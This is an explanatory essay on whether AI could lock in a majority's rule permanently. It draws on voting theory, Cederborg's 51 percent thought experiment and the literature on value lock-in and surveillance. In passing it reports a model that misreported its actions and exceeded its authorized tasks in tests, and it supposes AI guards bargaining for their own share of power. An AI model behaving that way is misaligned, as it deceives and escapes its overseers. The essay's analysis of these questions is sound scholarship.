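# Are fears of permanent AI-backed majority rule overstated?

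## What the fear says and what would have to be true

The permanent-majority scenario is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) keeps one majority's preferences in force indefinitely, and people who disagree have no way to reverse them. Suppose that in a few decades, AI systems in one country teach most pupils, draft most regulations and do most police work. All of these systems follow what 55 or 60 percent of the population wanted when engineers built them. The majority dislikes a small religious community and closes its schools. The community looks for sympathetic officials, but hardly any human officials remain. It tries to argue its case, but the systems through which people read and debate treat the matter as settled. Thirty years later, the members' grandchildren still live under these systems, and the settings have not changed.

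Few people doubt that majorities sometimes treat minorities badly. The dispute is over how likely AI is to make such treatment far more complete and far harder to undo. The fear could be overstated in two ways. The scenario might require so many things to go wrong together that it is too unlikely to deserve much weight. Or it might be a real possibility, but the evidence people usually cite for it, such as chatbots that lean towards popular opinions, concerns a much milder problem.

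### The older worry

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political writer who toured the United States in the early 1830s, gave the classic statement of the worry about majorities in *Democracy in America*, in the chapter *Unlimited Power of the Majority in the United States, and Its Consequences*. He argued that a majority facing a minority is like one person facing another, so anyone who grants that a single ruler may abuse absolute power has no ground for denying that a majority may do the same. He then asked where a wronged citizen could turn for help. In his account, public opinion belonged to the majority, the legislature represented it, the executive served it, its members made up the armed police and the juries, and in some states it even elected the judges.

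Tocqueville thought the majority's hold on opinion went deeper than its tyranny through law. A king can control what people do without changing what they want, but a majority influences both. He reported that Americans argued freely while a question was open and fell silent once the majority had decided it. A writer who went on dissenting kept his life and property but lost his career, and then his friends, who feared being shunned too.

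The English philosopher John Stuart Mill also described both channels in *On Liberty* (1859). He pointed out that "the people" who hold power are not the same people who live under it. The will of the people means in practice the will of the largest or most active part of them, or of those who manage to pass for the majority. He considered social pressure more formidable than many kinds of political oppression. Its penalties are milder, but it "leaves fewer means of escape" because it reaches into the details of ordinary life. *Tyranny of the Majority*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, lists the remedies Mill proposed for the political kind: proportional representation, educational qualifications, extra votes for some citizens and an open ballot. These remedies do little about social pressure.

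Tocqueville expected an all-powerful majority to keep changing how it ruled. He complained that American laws lasted a shorter time than laws anywhere else, because legislatures were elected every year and had almost unlimited authority, and that nearly all the states had amended their constitutions within thirty years. The majority's attention also shifted. Reformers persuaded the public to build humane new prisons, and during construction everyone forgot the old ones, which became worse than before. People who fear permanent AI-backed majority rule imagine a majority that is just as powerful but no longer fickle.

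Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, have since borrowed the vocabulary. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses "Tyranny of the Majority" for the danger of letting simple plurality voting settle a system's values, and looks for voting methods that protect minority views. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that an AI system can reflect majority values faithfully and still impose serious burdens on minorities, so successful alignment does not remove the problem.

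### What used to hold majorities back

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals an advanced AI should have, argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that in ordinary politics nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49 percent of a population without losses or risk. A narrow majority that barely cares about the persecution will therefore not vote for a policy that leads to civil war. His best-known thought experiment, about a 51 percent majority, removes this deterrent. The deterrent protects large minorities most. A group of 2 percent cannot threaten a civil war and has always had to rely on other protections.

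A minority could rely partly on the reluctance of the people who had to carry out the majority's orders. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville noted that the American central government left the execution of its decrees to town and county officers whom it often could not control, and he compared these local bodies to hidden breakwaters. Anthropic makes a more general version of this argument in the constitution it wrote for its Claude AI models. People who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work instead. Anthropic's argument is about individuals and small groups, and it applies only partly to majorities. A majority starts with more willing people than a dictator does, so the refusal of some officials restrains it less.

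In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes death as a natural brake on entrenched values, because even the firmest convictions weaken as new generations replace the old. The strength of this effect is uncertain. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reports evidence on both sides. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means here an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both findings concern autocrats, and neither measures the replacement of voters, which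 is the process that matters in a democracy.

Opinions also changed within a lifetime, often because of something outside the majority's control. Finnveden and his co-authors mention the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread, and Caplan's claim that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. If a majority governed the whole world, its members would have no outside society to compare with their own.

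### Majorities, minorities and lock-in

A majority on a question is more than half of the people whose views count, and it need not contain the same people from one question to the next. If three questions each divide a population 60 to 40, and a person's view on one gives no clue to their views on the others, then about 22 people in 100 win on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), about 6 lose on all three, and the rest win some and lose some. If the same 60 people win every time, the vote counts are identical, but the other 40 always lose. Those 60 form a solid majority, meaning that they are more than half of the population and agree with one another on every question being decided.

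Those 40 are an extreme case of a persistent minority, a group that loses on most issues it cares about, vote after vote. Tocqueville wrote that American parties accepted majority rule because each hoped to be the majority one day. An aristocracy can have no such hope, since it would have to give up the privileges that make it an aristocracy to win the majority over. He believed that the United States had as yet no permanent conflict of interests of this kind, but this judgement leaves out the people whom Americans then held in slavery. Mill found more hope in the history of religion. Sects that saw no chance of becoming majorities had to plead for permission to differ, and the case for religious liberty grew out of their pleas. He added that religious liberty hardly ever took hold except where many people had stopped caring about religious quarrels.

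Lock-in is a point after which some important feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, an informed observer could not tell before that point how the feature would turn out in the long run, but afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real probability. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to lock in such features for millions of years, but mostly leave aside how likely this is. Change can still be possible under their definition because, as MacAskill observes, the people in power may be able to alter a society but never want to.

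Lock-in also doesn't have to favour whoever is in the majority when it happens. A society could make its voting procedure permanent and leave everything else open to the voters, and a minority might welcome that. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for confident false beliefs that become entrenched across a population through feedback between people and language models (the programs behind chatbots). The models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and the range of ideas in circulation shrinks without anyone having to be coerced. The paper's simulations show this loss of diversity, and its analysis of real chatbot conversations partly supports the hypothesis.

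### How an AI system comes to lean towards a majority

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text. Later, in preference training, raters compare answers to the same request and choose the ones they prefer. The raters may be people or other AI systems. Developers use many of these choices to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

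If 70 raters in 100 prefer one answer to a moral question, a model trained hard enough towards high ratings may give that answer nearly every time, rather than seven times in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on how such training combines conflicting opinions, calls this effect preference collapse. The model's output concentrates on a few favoured answers, and majority views become even more dominant. The survey also describes remedies, including limits on how hard developers train for high ratings and separate training signals for different parts of the population, so the risk depends on developers' design choices.

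An AI system with a majority-tilted default is still far from a police state. Its standard behaviour leans towards what most people prefer, but users remain free to disagree with it, adjust it or leave. Enforced suppression is the use of AI to detect, prevent or punish dissent, and the people it affects cannot opt out. This distinction roughly follows the older one between opinion and law, so Mill's warning that mild pressure can be hard to escape when it is everywhere also applies to defaults.

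### Six conditions

Taken apart into steps, the permanent-majority scenario seems to need six conditions.

1. One majority agrees across many issues and holds together. A different 60 percent on every question would leave most people with victories to protect. If a small group merely passes for the majority, as Mill feared, its rule is a different danger with different remedies.

2. That majority wants to override the minority, or accepts it. Hatred is not necessary. If suppression costs the majority nothing, a faint preference or plain indifference could be enough.

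3. AI systems take on the majority's preferences at full strength. A system that gave each view its share, or declined to take sides on contested questions, would break this step.

4. Minorities have no other AI to turn to. Either a single system serves everyone, or all the systems on offer lean the same way and nobody can adjust them.

5. AI makes suppression cheap by replacing the people whose cooperation it needs. This is where the reluctant soldier and the distant county officer drop out.

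6. Nobody can undo the arrangement when opinion shifts. Without this condition the result might be harsh, but it would last only as long as the majority did, like the American laws that Tocqueville found so short-lived.

The scenario may not need all six conditions. A majority with an obedient police AI may have no use for chatbots that share its opinions, so condition 3, on AI systems taking on its preferences, may matter less than it seems. The same police could silence people who have excellent AI systems of their own, so condition 4, the lack of alternatives, may not be necessary either. A gentler version of the scenario might not need condition 5, cheap suppression, because people might stop forming dissenting views if every teacher, search tool and adviser leaned the same way for long enough.

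The conditions also affect one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities is risky. Six independent conditions, each with an even chance, would all hold about 1.6 percent of the time. But easy suppression could hold a majority together, because members who drifted away from it would be afraid to admit it, and a majority with that much control could also take away the minority's alternatives. The 1.6 percent figure also applies only if the scenario needs all six conditions.

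## A 51 percent majority and an AI that obeys it

In a thought experiment in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025), Cederborg imagines what he calls a sovereign AI, a powerful system that acts on its own in the world instead of carrying out orders one at a time. To set its goal, the AI works out what each of billions of people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which writers in this field call extrapolating them, and combines the answers with a voting rule. In the example, 51 percent of the population agree about everything, and they think it would be "sort of nice", other things being equal, if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. The AI does this even though nobody in the majority feels strongly about it.

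### The voting rule

The rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion, a standard requirement in voting theory. If one option would beat every other in one-on-one majority votes, it is the Condorcet winner, and the criterion requires the rule to choose it. This requirement is appealing for elections. If most voters prefer Ann to Ben and most prefer Ann to Carol, then electing anyone but Ann means overruling a majority.

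Suppose 51 of 100 people always vote together, and their first choice is for the AI to hurt the other 49 as much as it can. That option gets at least 51 votes against any alternative, whether it is a milder punishment or leaving the 49 alone. The harshest option is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the AI must choose it. Majorities sometimes form a preference cycle, in which no option wins all its contests, but that cannot happen when the same 51 people win every vote.

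A one-on-one vote records only which of two options a person prefers, not how strongly, so somebody who would not give up a cup of coffee to see the minority suffer counts as much as somebody trying to escape torture. The 49 also cannot buy safety by offering the majority all their property, because the AI could take the property and still hurt the 49, and the 51 prefer that.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a version of the criterion in which people vote on lotteries, such as a 60 percent chance of one policy and a 40 percent chance of another. This doesn't help the minority, because a lottery that gives the majority its first choice with certainty still beats any lottery that gives it a smaller chance, by 51 to 49.

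### Why ordinary majorities hold back

Cederborg does not object to the criterion in ordinary elections. People use it there to choose other people for offices with limited powers, within a system of formal and informal checks. A majority there must also consider possible resistance, so he expects it to hold back when it barely cares about the outcome.

Suppose that each member of the majority would gain 1 point from persecuting the minority and lose 1,000 from a civil war. If the chance of war is above 1 in 1,000, they should expect to lose more than they gain, and trying to crush nearly half of a population would usually carry a much greater risk than that. With an all-powerful AI the risk is zero, so even a gain of 1 point is enough reason to persecute. This explanation applies only to majorities with a weak desire to persecute. A majority that valued persecution at 500 points would accept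 any chance of war below one half.

Cederborg adds that extrapolation could make solid majorities more important than they are today, especially if many people turn out to value sharing the majority's views for its own sake.

### Bargaining as if one ballot will decide

One way to bring the risk back is to make the majority unsure of winning. Each person gets an AI delegate that represents exactly what that person wants. Before a final vote, the delegates must negotiate as if someone will draw one ballot at random and carry it out. Nobody actually draws a ballot, so the assumption only changes what the delegates are willing to agree to.

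Suppose that each person scores three outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Each of the 51 | Each of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority rules and hurts the minority | 101 | −1,000 |
| The two groups live in peace | 100 | 80 |
| The minority rules and ignores the majority | 0 | 100 |

In a straight majority vote, persecution beats either alternative by 51 to 49. If the delegates expect a random ballot, the majority has a 51 percent chance of 101 points and a 49 percent chance of 0, an average of about 52. The minority's average is −461 (0.51 × −1,000 + 0.49 × 100). Peace gives the majority 100 points, one fewer than persecution. Both groups prefer peace to the gamble, so all the delegates agree to vote for it.

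Small minorities benefit less from this arrangement. With 98 people against 2, the majority's average from the gamble rises to about 99. The majority would still choose peace, which is worth 100, but only because it gains so little from persecution. If persecution raised its score to 110 instead of 101, the gamble would average about 108, and the two people in the minority would have to offer more than peace to avoid persecution.

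As Cederborg recounts in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person torn between ethical theories could treat them as delegates in a parliament who bargain under a random ballot. In 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adapted the idea to people. He had proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very advanced AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, and the parliament offered a way to settle disagreements among them. In the Arbital encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he stresses that the result need not be a majority vote, because a few people with a strong preference can outweigh many with a weak one. For example, animal-rights activists would not have to seize control of the AI to protect animals, since few people would strongly want to hurt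 them.

### How the worst threat wins

Cederborg asked in a 2023 post what happens when some delegates represent people who sincerely want to hurt everyone else. Yudkowsky later gave a numerical example in the Arbital entry, in which 99 ordinary people agree with one another and one person wants to create Hell for all the rest. The ordinary people score Heaven at 1, nothing at 0, and Hell at −100. With a random ballot, they can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would rather give the hostile person the entire future, provided he does them no harm.

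In this example, his power grows with the harm he wants to do. If he only wanted the future for himself, leaving the others nothing, the 99 could expect 0.99 and would concede at most 1 percent of the future to win him over. If he wanted to inflict harm that they score at −10, they could expect 0.89 and would concede up to 11 percent. At −1,000, they could expect −9.01, so they would accept guaranteed suffering up to that level to avoid a small chance of something far worse.

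Cederborg's example has this last form. A few fanatics believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and they trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for the near-certainty of a lesser one. The lesser punishment can be as terrible as they like, so long as the AI can devise something much worse. Bluffing would not work, because the delegates represent what people really want. The result therefore depends on whether anyone would still want to torture others after learning more and thinking longer, which nobody knows.

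Bostrom's original parliament mostly avoided this problem because the ethical theories one person takes seriously rarely call for hurting each other. Among billions of people, some do want to hurt others. In 2023, seven years after adapting the parliament to people, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random ballot.

Cederborg considers two fixes. The first would let delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. This would leave them nothing to vote for, because in a population of billions every possible action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. The second would remove the random ballot. A handful of fanatics would then lose their power, but any solid majority, however narrow, could again do what it liked to everyone else.

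### Giving strong preferences more weight

Other writers would replace the majority vote with a method that measures how much people care. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), the philosopher Tyler John proposes aligning AI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning everything a person values and how much they value it. He points to bargaining theory and to quadratic voting, in which each extra vote a person casts on the same issue costs more than the last. He claims that suitably deep kinds of democracy avoid outcomes in which 51 percent get whatever they want.

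A simple scheme of this type protects the 49-person minority. It rescales each person's scores so that their best outcome counts as 1 and their worst as 0, then adds everyone's scores. With the figures in the table, persecution gets 51 points, one from each member of the majority, and peace gets about 99, because nearly everybody rates it close to their best outcome. But when 98 people face 2, persecution gets 98 points and wins if each member of the majority rates peace below about 0.98, so even a slight preference for persecution is enough to defeat the minority.

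A different way of rescaling can put one person in charge of everyone. Cederborg examines a method that adjusts each person's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. He imagines Bob, who wants one outcome and considers all the others equally worthless. Bob's scores hardly vary, so the adjustment greatly widens the gap between his favourite and the rest. If there are N possible outcomes, that gap becomes roughly the square root of N. For somebody who finds half of the outcomes good and half bad, the gap is only 2. With a million outcomes, Bob outvotes about 500 such people. With 10²² outcomes, he outvotes 50 billion, several times the number of people alive.

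Bargaining has its own weakness, which is that it helps a minority only when the majority also wants to avoid the default, meaning what happens if the talks fail. In Nash bargaining, the standard version, nobody accepts a deal that leaves them worse off than the default, and the best deal maximizes the product of everyone's gains. If the default is a random ballot, both groups in the table gain from peace. But if the majority already controls an obedient police force and can do as it likes without a deal, each of its members would lose a point under peace, so they have no reason to agree.

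A process that responds to everything people value will also respond to the wish to hurt others, unless its designers filter that wish out. In a 2023 post, Cederborg suggests a filter under which the AI would ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI considering it. The fanatics would then lose their threat, and the 51 percent could no longer use the AI to hurt the other 49 percent.

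He argues in the 2025 post that an AI with this kind of filter no longer does what the group wants. His example is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who does. Everyone else would like the AI to change him, and nobody disagrees about anything else. An AI that carries out the group's will would change Dave, so it can't also give him real influence over preferences about himself, which would mean leaving him alone. Cederborg considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI. His exception for well-being is also broad, because a majority that closes a religious community's schools may sincerely believe it is acting for the children's good.

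### Should anyone build such an AI?

The 51 percent example had already appeared in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), an essay that urges researchers to look for flaws in proposed goals for AI before anyone adopts them. One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that nobody should create a sovereign AI at all, because such a goal-directed system will always be too dangerous. He would prefer something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with researchers using powerful AI in secure labs and keeping it out of the economy. Seth Herd, commenting on the 2025 post, expects the first AGIs to follow instructions instead. He thinks such systems are easier to build and that their builders would rather serve their own goals than everyone's.

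Cederborg answers that neither objection rules out a sovereign AI later. Yudkowsky's own plan begins with a limited AI and turns to extrapolated volition only afterwards. In the discussion below the 2024 essay, Cederborg also describes how a majority might rush the decision. In this scenario, a global electorate controls a limited AI that has shut down all competing projects, and launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds vote. A large majority favours one design, but the other side is steadily winning converts. The majority launches its design while it still has the votes, before anyone has noticed a disastrous flaw in it.

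This story shows how the danger could outlast the first, more limited systems, but not how likely that is. Herd, another commenter on the essay, doubts that governments and armed forces would irreversibly hand power to any AI, even one they believed shared their values. If Herd is right, the nearer danger is an AI that follows the instructions of a government elected by a narrow majority. No voting rule would oblige that government to act on every faint wish of its supporters. It could also lose the next election, unless it used the AI to avoid holding one.

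### What the example takes for granted

Cederborg designed the example to test a voting rule, so he stipulates most of the six conditions. The majority agrees about everything (condition 1) and would like to see the minority hurt (condition 2). One AI acts for the whole population (condition 4), and suppressing the minority requires no sacrifice (condition 5). The Condorcet criterion then guarantees that the AI acts on the majority's preferences at full strength (condition 3). Given all this, he derives that even the faintest preference for hurting the minority is enough to meet condition 2.

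That result depends heavily on condition 1. The options are whole futures, which cover taxes and schools as well as the treatment of the 49. Suppose two of the 51 disagree with the others about taxes, and would rather have peace with the taxes they want than persecution with taxes they dislike. If the minority accepts their taxes, peace with those taxes beats the harshest future by 51 votes to 49. So the weaker the wish to persecute, the more fully a narrow majority has to agree on everything else for the harshest future to win.

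Condition 6, that nobody can undo the arrangement, does not follow from the voting rule. An AI that kept consulting people would stop hurting the 49 as soon as two members of the majority came to prefer peace. But an AI this powerful could build its own successor, and a solid majority could choose one that never consults anybody again. Whether such a successor could keep the same goals for centuries is an engineering question.

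## Whether AI could hold a majority's rules in place for good

Condition 6 of the permanent-majority scenario is that nobody can undo the arrangement when opinion shifts. No government has yet made its rule this secure. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such failures are weak evidence about the future, because foreign armies, ageing rulers, new technologies and disloyal soldiers destabilized earlier governments, and AGI could remove or weaken each of these causes.

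Their argument has three steps. People could store a detailed set of values without losing any of it. With enough investment, they could then build AI-run institutions that pursue those values faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. The authors claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal its own founders could never change.

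### Storing the rules

Written rules last a long time, but they rarely cover situations their authors did not foresee. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing a mind instead, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time learning from the founders how to handle unusual cases. Suppose a majority closes a religious community's schools, and a century later the community starts teaching its children at home through headsets. A written ban on schools might not cover this, but the stored mind could work out whether the founders would have banned it.

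Computer memory can also fail, but extra copies solve most of that problem. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of damage every year, and once a year the system resets all the copies to the value most of them hold. With three copies, the damaged ones outnumber the good ones about once in 3,400 years. With 11 copies, this happens about once in 2.3 billion years. The calculation assumes copies fail independently, which is false if one earthquake could destroy them all. An institution would therefore spread them around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase every copy.

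This method could preserve almost any rule. The paper's examples include reverence for a particular religion and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. If that group is today's majority, the second example comes close to the permanent-majority scenario. But the examples also include democratic decision-making. An institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders approved, such as voting or moral reflection. The technology could therefore satisfy condition 6 or help prevent anyone from ever satisfying it, depending on what people store.

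A persistent minority would need permanent rights in addition to a permanent guarantee of majority voting. Finnveden and his co-authors mention that people might want to make basic human rights permanent.

### Keeping the AI faithful

Stored rules have no effect unless AI systems carry them out reliably, and developers cannot yet guarantee this. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Apexa Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. A government that wanted to fix its rules for centuries could not safely hand them to such a system. But OpenAI found these faults by testing the model before release,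 and a government could use similar tests to select more reliable systems.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that alignment is unsolved, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, since human-level AI would be enough. An institution with no serious rivals could ban competing systems, so its own AI could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could spend years studying how the system works. Small errors would matter less to founders who expected human successors to make larger ones.

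These advantages mostly come after the institution has become dominant. While it is still competing for power, it may have to rely on AI that it has not had time to understand. A failure at that stage would not necessarily help minorities. If developers never solve alignment but keep building more capable systems, the paper predicts that AI with its own goals will end up ruling the world in place of ordinary politics.

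Even an AI that starts out faithful has to keep learning about the world, and this might change its goals. The paper's main remedy is to consult reset copies. In the headset case, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the facts, and compare their judgements. Less experienced copies would also question the more experienced ones. If they found that a system had abandoned a rule they never wanted broken, the institution could reset it.

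Such a procedure could make persuasion useless. Suppose an AI official spends years dealing with the religious community and comes to believe that closing its schools was unjust. A human official who changed sides might become the community's best hope. An institution determined to keep its original values would treat the AI's new opinion as a fault and restore the old version. It could also keep its systems away from arguments that tend to change their conclusions. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical and technological progress wherever it had the power.

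Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about aligning AI and preventing drift than about the rest of their argument. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could do so by stagnating. Oppressing a minority for a century would require much less stability, but a majority that wanted economic growth and new inventions would need its AI to keep learning without the AI's goals changing.

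### Holding on to power

The last part of the argument starts from a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic superiority. AI systems would do all the work it needed to survive, so a strike or a mutiny could not bring it down. Open revolt would fail because loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else and could watch anyone who seemed dangerous.

Finnveden and his co-authors estimate the cost of an extreme form of surveillance, in which a separate AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. At that price, watching a minority of one million people would cost $88 billion a year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall below $1 billion. These figures cover only the hardware and don't measure how well existing surveillance systems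 work.

According to the paper, an institution probably wouldn't need so much surveillance. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space to found one, but it might have little reason to censor them. Human dictators worry about ideas because their soldiers and officials might come to believe them. An institution with reliably loyal AI could let its subjects complain as much as they liked. It could also let them vote on its policies, so preventing revolutions would not by itself prevent peaceful change.

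### Which events could fix the future

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several events that could have lasting effects: the creation of institutions in which AGI enforces the rules, a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new beings, and the ability of people to rewrite their own beliefs and desires.

Some of these could happen without a dictator or a world government. A single country could use AGI to enforce a constitution at home, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty. Parents might choose their children's values, or a society might create AI citizens who already share its morality. If most parents followed the prevailing norms, fewer people in the next generation would be inclined to question them. MacAskill also suggests that social pressure could lead people to make their own convictions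 unshakeable. Mill's worry about public opinion would then apply to a majority that could no longer change its mind.

A government would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the leaders or their successors would have about a 42 percent chance of completing 17 steps, which add up to 1.3 million years of rule. If they could secure only ten years at a time, with the same 95 percent chance, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The argument therefore depends on each period of rule making the next one more secure, and many governments in history have instead lost control over time.

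MacAskill says he is not confident these events will occur. He still expects this century to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement, not a calculation. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, will begin within ten years.

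None of these estimates is a probability for the permanent-majority scenario. MacAskill's one-third estimate would also cover a future fixed under a dictator, a small group of companies or a tolerant constitution.

### Competition and change

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson criticizes an earlier version of this case from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill stressed that AI systems could be immortal. Hanson answers that cities, firms and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but people keep altering it, and old programs stop working properly as everything around them changes. Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could compete indefinitely.

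Reset copies are a partial answer to the first point. A nation's values change partly because new people replace the old ones, and no nation can bring back its founders to overrule them. But Hanson's example of software suggests that an AI that never changed could become less and less useful. If it kept adapting instead, its values might drift.

Hanson thinks lock-in would also require a single power to take over, and he doubts the easiest route to this, in which one AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He is more worried about the remedies in MacAskill's book, which favoured international rules to stop any one country from becoming too large and a long period of reflection before humanity made irreversible choices. Hanson objects that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between nations might itself lock in everyone's values. For minorities, this means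 a hostile majority could take control of an institution created to prevent lock-in.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), had already answered an earlier criticism on Hanson's blog. He argues that technology could remove several causes of change, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters and limits on what a government can monitor. He also expects governments to have less reason to seek change once they have little left to improve. Competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home may still face an attack from abroad.

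Karnofsky gives three reasons why even this competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers could divide up space and agree to leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. He thinks the result could be predictable even if competition continued, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings would tend to spread. Such a future might be terrible for many people, but it would not keep today's majority in charge.

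He adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that avoids it this century could still choose it in the next, but may never get to choose again once it has. If the probability were 1 percent every decade, the cumulative probability over a thousand years would be 63 percent. But the probability could fall if people used the intervening time to make lock-in harder. Karnofsky considers such a future possible, and says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning.

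### The liberal reply

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that writers on lock-in pay too little attention to political institutions. They defend markets and democratic government as the best way to manage even the far future. They compare recent warnings with those of Karl Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial capitalism but, in their view, failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond. Wages rose, political power spread, and democratic governments created welfare states.

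Goldstein and Salib object mainly to the assumption of a dominant institution, which they consider very strong because no government or other body in history has met the definition. They think the most important question is how such an institution could arise, which engineering alone cannot answer. In liberal democracies, voters can remove their rulers through elections, branches of government check one another, and individual rights limit what every branch can do. If AGI emerges under these conditions, they see no obvious path to a dominant institution.

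Goldstein and Salib also ask why anyone would agree to give one institution unchallengeable force. A plural system promises its participants that no group will consolidate power permanently, and such a proposal would break that promise. Finnveden and his co-authors had suggested that groups with different values could agree on a compromise and build AI systems to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that liberal societies already have contracts, laws and elections to make promises credible, and that people may not want a deal that is much harder to escape.

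Goldstein and Salib also doubt that fixed values would weaken the overall case for liberal institutions. They do not think a good future depends on moral progress, because markets can make people better off even when everyone in them is selfish. They accept that this argument is less convincing if a good life involves more than satisfying one's preferences. A minority that the majority has excluded from the markets and the vote also has little reason to be reassured by it.

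### If revolt becomes impossible

One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy depends on the threat of revolution. They take it from a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor population that might revolt. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that it may break the promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote to the poor solves this problem, because the elite cannot easily take it away. If AI made revolt impossible, the elite would have less reason to share power.

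Goldstein and Salib give two answers. New technology might strengthen citizens as well as governments, for instance by making powerful weapons cheaper and easier to obtain. The AI systems that protect a government may also have goals of their own. If they owned little, they might demand a share of the government's wealth, and the rulers would again have to bargain with someone who could threaten them.

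Neither answer offers minorities much protection. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would frighten the majority too, and could lead it to accept surveillance that makes revolt impossible. AI systems with their own goals might refuse to suppress a minority, but they could just as easily trade its safety for concessions from the majority. The second answer also assumes that alignment has partly failed, since rulers would not need to bargain with AI that reliably did as it was told.

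### Whether the institutions would survive

The reply depends heavily on the condition "if AGI emerges in liberal democracies". Elections and courts restrain a government only while they keep working, and a government with obedient AI would find it easier to ignore them. MacAskill counts India and Turkey, which both hold elections, among the countries whose leaders have recently succeeded in entrenching their power. Goldstein and Salib expect existing institutions to need reform, perhaps radical reform, and they give an example of what could go wrong.

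If every AI had a vote, people could manufacture a majority by creating millions of AI systems that shared their opinions, and whoever could afford the most computing power would win the election. Goldstein and Salib call this a variation on the tyranny of the majority. They suggest capping the total share of votes that AI systems can cast, or limiting how fast such systems can multiply. They would probably put such rules in a constitution, where ordinary majorities couldn't change them. So they also want some rules, those that keep political competition fair, to be very hard to change.

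Domestic checks do less to stop one country from outgrowing the others. Suppose two countries' AI capabilities double every year and one country is six months ahead. The leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable. But if each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting with one year, the leader will be nearly nine times as capable within two years. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to concentrate power in roughly this way, with one country or alliance pulling far ahead. That country could be a democracy with honest elections, and its voters could decide what to do with the advantage.

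A majority may not need to dominate the world to control its own country permanently. No government has ever had uncontested power over the whole world, but many have come close within their own borders. The objection that a dominant institution has no precedent is therefore weaker when applied to permanent majority rule in a single country. Foreign pressure could still end such a regime, as it ended many earlier ones, unless the regime were strong enough to ignore it.

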